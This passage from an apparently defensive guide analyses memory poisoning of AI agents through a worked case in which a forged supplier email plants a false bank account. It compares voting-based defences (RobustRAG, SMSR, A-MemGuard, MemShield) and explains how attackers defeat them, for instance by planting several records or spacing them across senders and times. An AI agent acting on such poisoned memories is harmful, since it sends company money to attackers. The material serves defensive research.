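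If the software drops a rejected record, a wrongly rejected fact disappears without anyone noticing, and an investigator loses evidence of a real attack. The software could instead quarantine the record, keeping it where the agent can't retrieve it. SAGE-Mem, the system in *Before It Persists*, similarly distinguishes evidence from belief. It may keep an observation as evidence, but it promotes it to a lasting belief only if the observation has enough independent support and conflicts with nothing.

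In the Halden case, three judges who see only the new record would probably vote 3–0 to store it, because firms do change banks. If the software also shows them the four older records, they can see the conflict and vote to hold the new one. They would vote the same way if Halden really had moved its account, so the useful response is to call Halden on a number the company already had.

### Several models reading the same memories

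A model panel votes at the time of the request. The software retrieves the relevant memories once and gives the same text to each model. Each model fills in the payment form, and the software compares the account numbers, which it can do exactly after removing spaces. The software uses the number that at least two of the three models give, or refers the request to the employee if all three differ.

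Voting discards the losing answer without identifying the record that caused the disagreement, so a poisoned record stays in the store and returns with the next request. The software should log every dissenting answer together with the records the models read, and someone should review them.

All three models in the Halden case read the same five records. Four contain the old number, and the latest contains a new one with a note that the firm has moved. A sensible reader would use the new number, so the panel may well vote 3–0 for the attacker's account. Using different models doesn't help much when the natural reading of the evidence is wrong.

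A panel looks more promising against text that sways some models but not others. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on a retrieved poisoned memory 60%, 79% and 89% of the time. If those three formed a panel and their errors were independent, at least two would follow the memory in about 87% of cases. That is hardly better than Gemini alone and much worse than Claude alone, because each model fails more than half the time. Requiring all three to agree before a payment goes ahead would work better. Under the same assumption, all three would follow the memory in about 42% of cases.

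### One model reading separate parts of memory

In a split-memory vote, each vote is based on different evidence. The idea comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds passages from a document index to the prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, asks the model to answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A hostile passage can then spoil only the answer from its own group.

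For multiple-choice questions the combination is an ordinary vote. Suppose the harmless passages give the leading answer $A$ votes and the runner-up $B$ votes, and the attacker controls $k'$ further passages, each in its own group. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

$$A - B > k'$$

This holds whatever the hostile passages contain, even if the attacker knows the defence. Xiang and colleagues could therefore count the questions on which the correct answer was guaranteed. With ten web passages, one of them hostile, a small Mistral model was guaranteed to answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For questions with short written answers, the guaranteed share was 26% to 38%, depending on the model, dataset and method. The guarantee falls to zero when half the passages are hostile.

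Written answers need another method because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" don't match as text. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each one only once per answer, so a malicious answer can't gain weight by repeating itself. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers and has the model answer from those alone. Another version adds up the probabilities that the isolated runs give to each possible next word. Against two known attacks, RobustRAG cut attack success rates to 15% or less, from over 90% in some tests.

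In the Halden case, the model answers five times, using a different record each time. The genuine number wins 4–1 over the attacker's, and because each answer came from one record, the software can identify the record to quarantine. But if Halden really had changed banks, the correct new number would also lose 4–1, and the company would send money to an account that may have closed. The software should therefore show the employee any disagreement over an account number, whichever side has more votes.

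This design also needs several records that answer the question. If the assistant overwrites the old number with the new one, only one record remains and there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning during memory formation, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check in this case, without declaring the record safe. A company that uses a split-memory vote should keep earlier values of important fields.

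### From documents to agent memory

RobustRAG assumes a fixed collection of documents, whereas an agent adds to its memory as it works. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) mentions a successor, ReliabilityRAG, which maps the contradictions between documents to find the largest set that don't contradict each other, but it also assumes a fixed collection. An attacker who can keep writing to an agent's memory could plant a record in every group, so SMSR draws records at random instead.

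SMSR first rejects any record without a valid cryptographic signature from the company's server. This stops someone who writes directly to the database, but not the Halden email, because the assistant saves that record itself and the server signs it. For such cases, SMSR retrieves up to 20 records and runs the model five times, each time on five of those records drawn at random. A judge model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

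With one false record among $m$ candidates and $k$ records in each run, a run includes the false record with probability $q = k/m$. If every such run produces the attacker's answer, the chance that the attacker wins at least three of the five runs is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} q^i (1-q)^{5-i}$$

For 20 candidates this is 10.4%, and Sharma measured 8.0% in 450 trials. For 11 candidates it is 41.5%, and he measured 37.8%. He also tested attacks in which the agent wrote the false record itself during a conversation, as in the Halden case. These succeeded in 65.3% of trials without a defence and 5.3% with SMSR.

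The five Halden records are too few for SMSR's standard settings, because every run would read all five, including the false one. With two records per run, the same formula gives the attacker a 32% chance, and with one it gives about 6%. Putting each record in its own fixed group is better here, since the false record then affects only one run. Random drawing works better when the store is large and the attacker may have planted several records.

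### How A-MemGuard works

Wei and colleagues released A-MemGuard in October 2025, and it later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It compares memories and keeps a separate store of past errors.

When a request arrives, the agent retrieves several related memories, four in most of the experiments. For each memory, the model works out what answer it would lead to and condenses the argument into a reasoning path, a chain of entities joined by relations. In the payments assistant, a path might link Halden to an account number through the relation "banks with". A judge model then writes a consensus plan from all the paths and checks each path against it. The software removes the memories whose paths deviate, and the agent acts on the rest.

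The judge picks the most frequent or most coherent line of reasoning without counting votes, so it can choose a minority view, and there is no fixed rule for ties. Under the published instructions, the judge also assesses whether each path is safe, so the procedure is partly a safety check.

The deviating path goes into a second store, the lesson memory. Before the agent carries out a plan, the software also turns that plan into a path and searches for similar past errors. If it finds any, it adds them to the prompt as warnings and the model revises the plan. This is meant to stop a cycle in which an agent saves the result of one poisoned decision and later treats it as a precedent. But if the judge rejected Halden's genuine new account, the lesson memory would warn the agent against the correct payment.

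Wei and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two search methods called DPR and REALM. They used AgentPoison against an agent that answers general-knowledge questions and one that works with hospital records. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded from start to finish:

| Agent | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, A-MemGuard | Hospital records, no defence | Hospital records, A-MemGuard |
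|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0% | 23.3% | 100% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 48.1% | 42.9% | 100% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2% | 18.0% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 53.8% | 34.4% | 100% | 6.4% |

*A-MemGuard* reports cutting attack success by "over 95%", a claim its conference listing repeats. That figure applies to the retrieval stage of the hospital test, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Some of the remaining end-to-end successes may be ordinary errors by the agents, since with the DPR search the defended agents answered only 64% to 71% of harmless hospital questions correctly.

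The researchers compared A-MemGuard with an LLM that audited the retrieved memories, a small trained classifier and a filter for unnatural wording. On hospital records, the attack still succeeded in 72% to 100% of tasks against the best of these three, depending on the agent. A-MemGuard's lead was smaller on general knowledge, and in one set-up the attack succeeded 23.8% of the time with the classifier and 23.3% with A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard reduced MINJA's success rate from about two thirds to about a quarter on both models.

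The effect on normal work varied. With GPT-4o-mini and DPR, accuracy on harmless hospital questions fell from 83.0% to 71.3%, while accuracy on general knowledge rose from 63.0% to 76.7%. In a worked example, the judge removed a harmless memory because it was related to the question but didn't answer it.

Retrieving more memories made the defence stronger. In the hospital test with Llama and DPR, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 42.1% with two memories, 36.2% with four and 4.3% with eight. But retrieving more memories helped the attacker against the undefended agent that Sunil and colleagues tested, so a developer who retrieves many memories to strengthen the comparison should make sure the agent never falls back to reading them all unchecked.

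In the same test, turning off both the comparison and the lessons raised the attack's success rate from 36.2% to 71.3%. Turning off the lessons alone raised it to just 40.6% but cut accuracy from 63.8% to 38.3%. So the comparison provided most of the protection against the attack, and the lessons mattered more for accuracy.

A-MemGuard relies on most memories being harmless. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated it in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* by planting enough forged entries to form the consensus. If only one of the five records about Halden were false, A-MemGuard would probably detect the deviation, although its judge might accept the new number as a normal update.

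### Matching answers and breaking ties

The choice of matching method can decide who wins. In a test with 15 questions, Sharma counted the same five answers to each question in two ways. When the software looked for the most common wording, the attacker won in 93.3% of cases. When a judge labelled the answers by meaning and the software counted labels, the attacker won in 13.3%. (The second figure settled at 37.8% when he repeated the test 30 times.)

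Choosing the most common text can favor the attacker, because a false fact tends to produce the same sentence each time, while answers without it vary. If two runs state the attacker's limit of $50,000 in identical words and three runs express uncertainty in three different ways, the attacker's answer wins with two of the five votes.

Wei and colleagues tried converting each reasoning path into numbers and flagging those far from the average. At all five thresholds, the poisoned hospital records still got through retrieval, and the attack succeeded in at least 72% of tasks. They also tried flagging paths that belonged to no cluster. One strict setting kept out every poisoned record but left only 38.3% of harmless questions answered correctly. A looser setting restored accuracy to 63.8%, but the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time. They chose an LLM as the judge because it needed no threshold.

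Each of Sharma's test questions, however, came with a correct answer and a malicious one for the judge to look for. Nobody has that list in live use, and a judge that could recognise a malicious answer could block it without a vote. A company can still use a judge to group answers that mean the same thing, but grouping them doesn't show which answer is true.

Payments hardly need a judge, because the software can require an account number and compare the digits. It should do the same for every other field with a fixed form, such as amounts, dates and email addresses, and use a judge only for free text.

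A voting system needs a written rule for breaking ties. SMSR takes the most common label, and with five runs and three labels the result can be 2–2–1. Its mathematical guarantee is based on the attacker needing three votes, so it holds only if the software resolves such ties against the attacker. RobustRAG can also produce ties because it leaves out runs that answer "I don't know". If only one of Halden's four genuine records contained the account number, the vote would be 1–1 with three abstentions.

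When two candidate words are nearly tied, one version of RobustRAG uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages. That works for common knowledge, but a model can't know Halden's account number and might invent one. If the vote on a payment is tied, the system should stop the payment and refer it to a person, along with the records behind each answer. It should count a run that fails or returns unreadable output as a missing vote, and require a minimum number of valid votes for any decision.

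### What voting costs

The number of model calls depends on the design, and the delay depends on whether the software can make them at the same time:

| Design | Calls per decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Write jury with three judges | 3 for each new record | Time of the slowest judge, before the record becomes available |
| Model panel with three models | 3 for each answer, plus 1 if a judge compares them | Time of the slowest model, plus the judge |
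| RobustRAG with ten isolated passages | 10, plus 1 in the keyword version | 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as normal RAG |
| SMSR with five runs | 10, compared with 1 | About twice as long if the runs are parallel |
| A-MemGuard with four memories | About 9 before the agent plans its action | More than one round, since the judge needs all the paths first |

The figure for A-MemGuard includes four calls for the paths, one for the consensus plan and four for the checks. Under the published instructions, a single call checks all the paths, so the total would be lower. Wei and colleagues found that token use rose from about 3,600 to 7,800 per task. RobustRAG's delay is smaller than you would expect from ten calls because each call processes only one passage.

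A write jury can run in the background without making the employee wait, but it checks every record, including those the assistant never uses again. If the assistant saves 300 records and prepares 40 payments a day, a three-model jury makes 900 calls, while a five-way split-memory vote on each payment makes 200. The company can reduce the jury's work by applying fixed rules first, as Sunil and colleagues did in a write gate that called a model only when the rules were inconclusive. It could also limit the jury to records that feed a payment or an outgoing email.

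### Different models or one model repeated

The case for paying several model providers depends on different models making different mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested this for memory poisoning by comparing voters from different model families with repeated runs of one model on the same poisoned records.

Sharma's test partly addresses the question. He ran SMSR with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and the attack succeeded in 8.0% of cases with each. He never combined the two models in one vote, and both come from Anthropic. The identical results suggest that the random selection of records provided the protection and that the choice of model mattered little.

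*The Consensus Trap* (2026) did mix models, putting 72 reasoning and mathematics questions to five models from three developers. It used strongly worded instructions to corrupt some of them. With two corrupted models, the majority was right 93.1% or 97.2% of the time, depending on which two. With three, accuracy was 63.9% if they included the largest model and 87.5% if they didn't. The three corrupted models often failed to win the vote, so some of them must have resisted or given different wrong answers. The Halden case differs from this test because its models are sound and the evidence given to them is false.

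*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that, in its experiments, the models in mixed committees made different enough errors for voting to help. This may not hold for plausible false records, which could mislead every model in the same way.

A company can cheaply compare four arrangements using its own supplier records. It would plant the same false records in each test and allow each arrangement five calls: one model five times on all the records, five models on all the records, one model on five separate parts, and five models on one part each. The last uses no more calls than the split-memory vote and adds whatever benefit different models bring. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence for separating the records is stronger than the evidence for adding models.

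## When a majority vote gives the wrong answer

A majority vote is more accurate than a single model only if each model is usually right and the models tend to make different mistakes. A plausible false record can undermine both conditions, because it may mislead most of the models in the same way.

### What independent voters add

The French mathematician Condorcet set out the case for majority decisions in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and one voter's mistakes reveal nothing about another's. Three such voters choose correctly if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. For $p = 0.8$ the sum is $0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$. For any odd number $n$ of voters,

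$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. If $p$ is below 0.5, it falls towards 0, because the voters' more common answer is then the wrong one.

Correlated errors can erode or even reverse the majority's advantage, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out. Suppose that in a share $c$ of cases all the voters give one common verdict, which is right with probability $p$, and that otherwise they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

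$$P = c\,p + (1-c)\,P_{\text{maj}}$$

The table gives the share of correct decisions, with $c = 0.5$ in the last row:

| Each voter alone | Three voters | Five voters | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, independent | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 40%, independent | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 80%, common verdict half the time | 84.8% | 87.1% | 89.0% |

In the last row, adding voters cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because the common verdict is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it applies.

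The relevant $p$ is a voter's accuracy on the item under attack. A model might fill in 99% of ordinary payment forms correctly and still act on 60% of the poisoned memories it retrieves, the rate Pulipaka and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the vote concerns a poisoned memory, that model's accuracy is 40%, and adding two more voters like it would make the majority less accurate.

### Programs and models that fail together

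Software engineers ran into correlated errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile, then ran every program on one million random tests.

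Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests, but this happened in 1,255. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same subtle mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes.

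Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccurate statements.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They picked the same one 60% of the time. On a larger leaderboard the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate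 models, even when their makers and architectures differed. A company that buys the strongest model from each of three providers may therefore get voters that tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and calculated

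$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. That correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from independent judges would almost certainly have been right. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable readings, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, but Kim and colleagues' finding on accuracy gives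 little reason to expect stronger models to be more independent.

The same study used two other sets of sentences. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a 15-model majority with its best member on legal questions:

| Test | Models in the panel | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
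| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On the legal questions, at least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing a panel with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, because a company may not know in advance which model will be best on its own work. Kohli cites earlier research in which panels beat their average member.

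In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which accepted or rejected factual claims, maths solutions, program code and answers to trick questions. When they asked one model the same question several times, its errors were nearly identical, and a majority vote over three runs gained almost nothing. Errors from open models of different families had a correlation of about 0.6. This supports using different models rather than repeated runs of one model when every voter reads the same material, although the tests didn't involve poisoned memory.

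Li and Hai measure the correlation $\rho$ between the hidden scores that they infer behind each yes-or-no vote, so their 0.6 isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.391. Under their model, an endlessly large majority still errs with probability

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time and $\rho = 0.6$, this gives about 14%, compared with 20% for one voter. Correlations varied widely between pairs of models. Over most of the measured range, between 21% and 90% of the single voter's error would remain.

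### Shared training and attacks that transfer

Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they can pick up the same conventions and misconceptions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions. Four of the six were genuine errors, each from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models used. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that write and test software, because a tester that runs on the same model as the builder may repeat the builder's misreading even if it never sees the builder's work. In the Halden case, the models have probably all learned that suppliers sometimes change banks, so they may all find the attacker's email ordinary.

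Shared weaknesses also help an attacker who can't reach the company's models. The attacker can refine a text on a public model and then send it to the company. In a vote among three models, the text has to mislead only two.

The same attack can work much better on one model than another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attacks on five models, each planting documents in the collection the model searches. The attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases on GPT-5.3 and 93.3% on Llama 4. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found all ten of its models substantially vulnerable, though Claude was markedly more resistant than the others. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested eight models from four vendors and found that the most effective attack depended on the model. A mixed panel therefore makes the attacker's work harder, but a buyer should measure how often the same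 poisoned record fools each member before relying on the panel.

### Several models reading one false record

Even models with nothing in common can reach the same wrong answer if they read the same false record. They may agree because the record is plausible, and they all rely on that one piece of evidence, so their agreement isn't evidence that the record is true.

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose counting sources of evidence instead of voters. Their measure is the smallest number of faulty sources that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If five reviewers vote, three approvals are enough, and one outdated data feed reaches three of them, the measure is one. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can't increase this number. Two databases copied from the same corrupted original count as one source.

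They simulated three reviewers deciding on unsafe actions when one source was corrupted:

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe approvals, two of three needed | Unsafe approvals, all three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three times | The corrupted source for all | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | The corrupted source for all | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three times | Separate sources, one corrupted | 6.7% | 0.1% |
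| Three different models | Separate sources, one corrupted | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Giving the reviewers separate evidence also made them disagree in about 91% of cases instead of 26%, which would give the company a warning. These reviewers were simple programs that passed on a fault with a set probability, not language models, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic but can't measure how much real models differ in accepting a false source. He and Yu published 120 tasks for testing that with real models.

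Asking one model the same question repeatedly can make a false record look even more certain. *When Context Bites* (2026) found that poisoned passages made Llama-3.1-8B more confident on general-knowledge questions, and that its repeated answers converged on the attacker's answer.

Models have at least some protection against false records about public facts. A model could reject a record that placed Paris in Spain, for example, because of what it learned in training. But a supplier's account number is private, so an outside model has nothing to compare it with. The model could check the number's length and check digits, but a fraudster's real account would pass. Voting therefore probably works less well for supplier records than general-knowledge tests suggest.

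*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) recreates this situation in an experiment with groups of model agents. The researchers assigned the true value at random, so no model could know it from training. Their verification step reads the value from the authoritative source and writes it into the shared record without asking any model to endorse it. Halden's equivalent is the phone call to the supplier.

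### When false records outnumber true ones

Giving each voter a different record solves the shared-input problem only if most of the records are true. Suppose the assistant retrieves five records about Halden, and three contain the attacker's account number. A split-memory vote that gives each run one record will work as designed and still return the false number, 3–2.

A majority vote can give the wrong answer even if almost all the stored records are genuine, because it counts only the retrieved ones. A company might hold ten genuine records about Halden and three false ones. If the false ones resemble the request more closely, the search returns all three and only two genuine ones. One false email can also produce several records without further effort from the attacker. The assistant may save the account number from the email, repeat it in a session summary and include it in a routine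 for paying Halden. If each counts as a vote, one email gets three votes, so the software should count records from the same message as one.

SMSR's random sampling helps less as the number of false records grows. Sharma gives a formula for this case. If $t$ of the $m$ candidate records are false and each run reads $k$ of them, the chance that a run reads at least one false record is

$$q = 1 - \binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

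At the standard settings, with 20 candidates, the attacker's chance of winning at least three of the five runs is at most about 10% with one false record, 40% with two and 68% with three.

A-MemGuard has the same weakness, although the attacker who defeated it in the tests by Karamchandani and colleagues could write to the store repeatedly.

### Detecting coordinated records with MemShield

Several false records planted by one attacker may be detectable from when and how they arrived. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a defence based on this. For each batch of records that a search returns, four in the main tests, the defence checks who or what wrote each record, when, and with what context tag, such as the session it came from.

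The first of MemShield's three tiers doesn't call a language model. It calculates three numbers for the batch:

- the share of record pairs written within a short time of each other
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records
- the largest share of records with the same context tag

A small formula with learned weights combines the three numbers into a score. MemShield flags any batch that scores above a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of scores for harmless batches. In the researchers' example, one writer added three of the four records within four seconds in the same session. The three numbers are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, which give a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78.

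If the first tier doesn't flag the batch, a language model estimates the probability that each record is malicious, and the highest of these becomes the batch's score. MemShield flags the batch if its score exceeds a second threshold. Otherwise, the third tier lets the batch through.

The researchers set the second threshold by split-conformal calibration. They run the judge on $N$ harmless batches and place the threshold near the top of the scores it gives them. If later harmless batches are similar to these, the judge flags one with a probability of at most

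$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 30$, the limit is about 8.2%. Calibration also exposes a useless judge before any attack. Mistral-7B rated so many harmless records as almost certainly malicious that its threshold rose to 1.0, and it could flag nothing.

The tests combined four small or medium-sized models, three search methods and four sets of questions. The table gives the average share of poisoned batches that each method detected:

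| Judge model | Judge alone | Metadata alone | Full MemShield | Harmless batches that MemShield flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

MemShield made 67.8% fewer model calls than judging every record. But in this table, almost all of the detection came from the metadata, and the judge added no measurable amount.

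The false alarm rate averaged 9.6%, above the 8.2% limit, although Deshmukh and Das write in their abstract that the results are within it. The formula limits only the judge's false alarms, and the metadata tier adds its own. At 9.6%, a company that prepares 40 payments a day would see about four false alarms a day.

Detection depends on the attacker leaving traces. MemShield found 73% of attacks with two poisoned records in the batch, 93% with three and all of them with four or more. Detection fell to 73% when the attacker used several writers, and to 47% when the attacker also disguised the timing and context tags. A single false record is outside MemShield's scope, and so is the original Halden email. Anyone planting three false Halden records by email could easily send them weeks apart from different addresses.

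MemShield might also flag genuine records. Halden's real invoices come from one sender and may all carry the supplier's tag, so they would score high on two of the three measures. The company would have to calibrate MemShield on its own supplier records. It would also have to store each record's sender as its writer, because the signal disappears if the software lists the assistant as the writer of everything. *GuardRAG* (2026), which looks for suspicious groups in the text of retrieved documents, has similar limits. A few poisoned documents may form too weak a pattern to detect, and honest documents that closely agree can look coordinated.

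The metadata must also be accurate. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), another defence that relies on it, assumes that attackers can't forge these fields and wasn't tested against attackers who do. *MemSentry* (2026), which checks each record before saving it, points out that MemShield acts only after malicious records are already in the store. The delay has an advantage, because a check on one new record can't detect that two more like it will arrive later.

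### Where voting does help

Voting is worth the extra computation when most of the retrieved memory is clean, the voters have separate evidence, and they can check the answer.

Separate evidence also helps outside security. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to identify types of speaker in recordings of council meetings. All three ran on the same model but received different inputs, and between 24% and 30% of each one's errors were made by it alone. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. Similarly, the payments assistant could give one voter the paid invoices, another the signed contract and a third the company's supplier database. A second model reading the same email would add much less.

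Models are less likely to all be wrong together when the answer can be checked. The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, but they were on about 3% of the science questions. In accounts work, models could reasonably vote on whether an email asks for a change of bank details, because the answer is in the email, but they shouldn't vote on who owns an account.

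The company also has to decide how many votes a payment needs. Li and Hai found that choosing this number from the costs of each mistake cut losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlated errors as well cut them by another 3%. Suppose that each of three independent models approves 95% of genuine payments and 40% of fraudulent ones:

| Rule | Genuine payments approved | Fraudulent payments approved |
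|---|---|---|
| At least two of three approve | 99.3% | 35.2% |
| All three approve | 85.7% | 6.4% |

If a fraudulent payment costs €20,000 and blocking a genuine one costs €20, requiring all three models to approve a payment is cheaper than a majority vote when more than about one payment in 2,100 is fraudulent. However, if the models gave a common verdict half the time and voted independently otherwise, requiring all three to approve would let through 23% of fraudulent payments, compared with 6% if they always voted independently.

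## Checking what a product that claims these defences does

Most companies will buy a product or install an open-source package whose maker claims it stops goal hijacking and memory poisoning, rather than build an intent classifier or voting system themselves. A component's name is weak evidence of what it does. In the agent-governance skill described earlier, "semantic intent classification" consisted of nine text patterns. "Consensus" can refer to any of three voting designs.

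### A procedure for buyers

A buyer can collect five things about a product and compare each with a specific attack. For the payments assistant, those attacks are the Monday hijack and the Halden poisoning.

| What to collect | What to write down | What to ask about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The exact wording, its date, and the component it credits | Which step of the attack would this component stop? |
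| The documentation | What the component receives, the verdicts it can give, and what follows each verdict | Does it receive the attacker's text or record, and the employee's request? |
| The code | The version, the functions it contains, and whether a normal installation runs them | Does it run at a point that the attack has to pass? |
| The test set | The number of hostile and harmless items, who wrote them, and the version tested | Does any item resemble this attack? |
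| The stated gaps | The attacks that the maker excludes, and the settings that the customer must change | Does the maker exclude this attack? |

Each note needs a date or a version number, because a claim and a manual may describe different releases. If they conflict, the code of the version the company will install shows which is right. A buyer who can't read code can still observe the product running. For example, a panel of three models has to make at least three model calls, which will appear in a network log or on a bill.

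### Microsoft's claim and the documents that followed

Microsoft released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks each proposed action against rules set by the company using it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, by the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, pairs each risk in OWASP's agentic top ten with a component. It lists a "semantic intent classifier" for goal hijacking and a Cross-Model Verification Kernel (CMVK) with majority voting for memory poisoning. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* repeated both claims without testing them.

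The announcement also mentions more than 9,500 software tests. These check that the code behaves as its developers intended, for example that a forbidden tool call fails, but they don't measure how many hostile emails a classifier catches. The announcement gives no detection rate, false positive rate or attack success rate for either defence.

Its stated speed is under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions. That is unlikely to include running a trained language model, since even the smaller version of PromptGuard 2 takes 19 milliseconds, and it can't include a call to an outside one. Microsoft later confirmed that the figure covers only the checking of fixed rules.

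Four other documents match components to the two threats. A Microsoft employee who posts as mosiddi (2026) explained the architecture in *Agent Governance Toolkit* on 9 April. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* is a self-assessment, with a warning that no outside auditor has validated it. Microsoft's *Agent OS* describes the package that contains the policy engine. The fourth is the page for version 4.1.0 of the whole toolkit on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

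| Document | Date | Goal hijacking | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 April 2026 | Semantic intent classifier | CMVK with majority voting |
| Architecture post | 9 April 2026 | Text patterns and a semantic intent classifier | No component named |
| Self-assessment, version 1.0 | Undated | Text patterns, rated "Full" | Tamper-evident log, rated "Partial" |
| Agent OS page | Undated | Text patterns, rated "Full" | MemoryGuard, rated "Full" |
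| Toolkit page, version 4.1.0 | After 30 April 2026 | Policy engine, listed as covered | Virtual file system and CMVK, listed as covered |

The announcement and the toolkit page both credit CMVK with defending against memory poisoning, while the self-assessment and the Agent OS page each credit something else. The toolkit changes quickly, and different people may have written these pages at different times, which could explain the difference. According to the self-assessment, the toolkit had no module for isolating memory or checking its integrity. A vendor has little reason to understate its own coverage, so a buyer should trust the "Partial" rating until Microsoft shows which later version added such a module.

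### What the intent classifier checks

According to mosiddi, the policy engine first compares an action with text patterns, and a semantic classifier then looks for dangerous goals however the attacker phrases them. This is a danger check, and the post lists three labels: destroying data, sending data out, and gaining extra privileges. In the post's sample code, the engine receives the action's name and details, the agent's identifier and the policies in force, but not the user's request, so it couldn't perform a request check.

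The Monday hijack might get the label for sending data out, but so might a requested email to the company's auditor. The engine can't tell them apart because it has no copy of the request. A payment to a stranger fits none of the three labels. The company would need its own rule for payments, and mosiddi warns that customers must review and adapt all the sample rules before real use.

When an action is labelled dangerous, the engine blocks it, asks a person, or lowers the agent's trust score, depending on the policy. The score runs from 0 to 1,000, and by default an agent below 400 can only read. The buyer should find out whether the action still goes ahead when the policy only lowers the score, because a lower score would not stop a payment that had already gone through.

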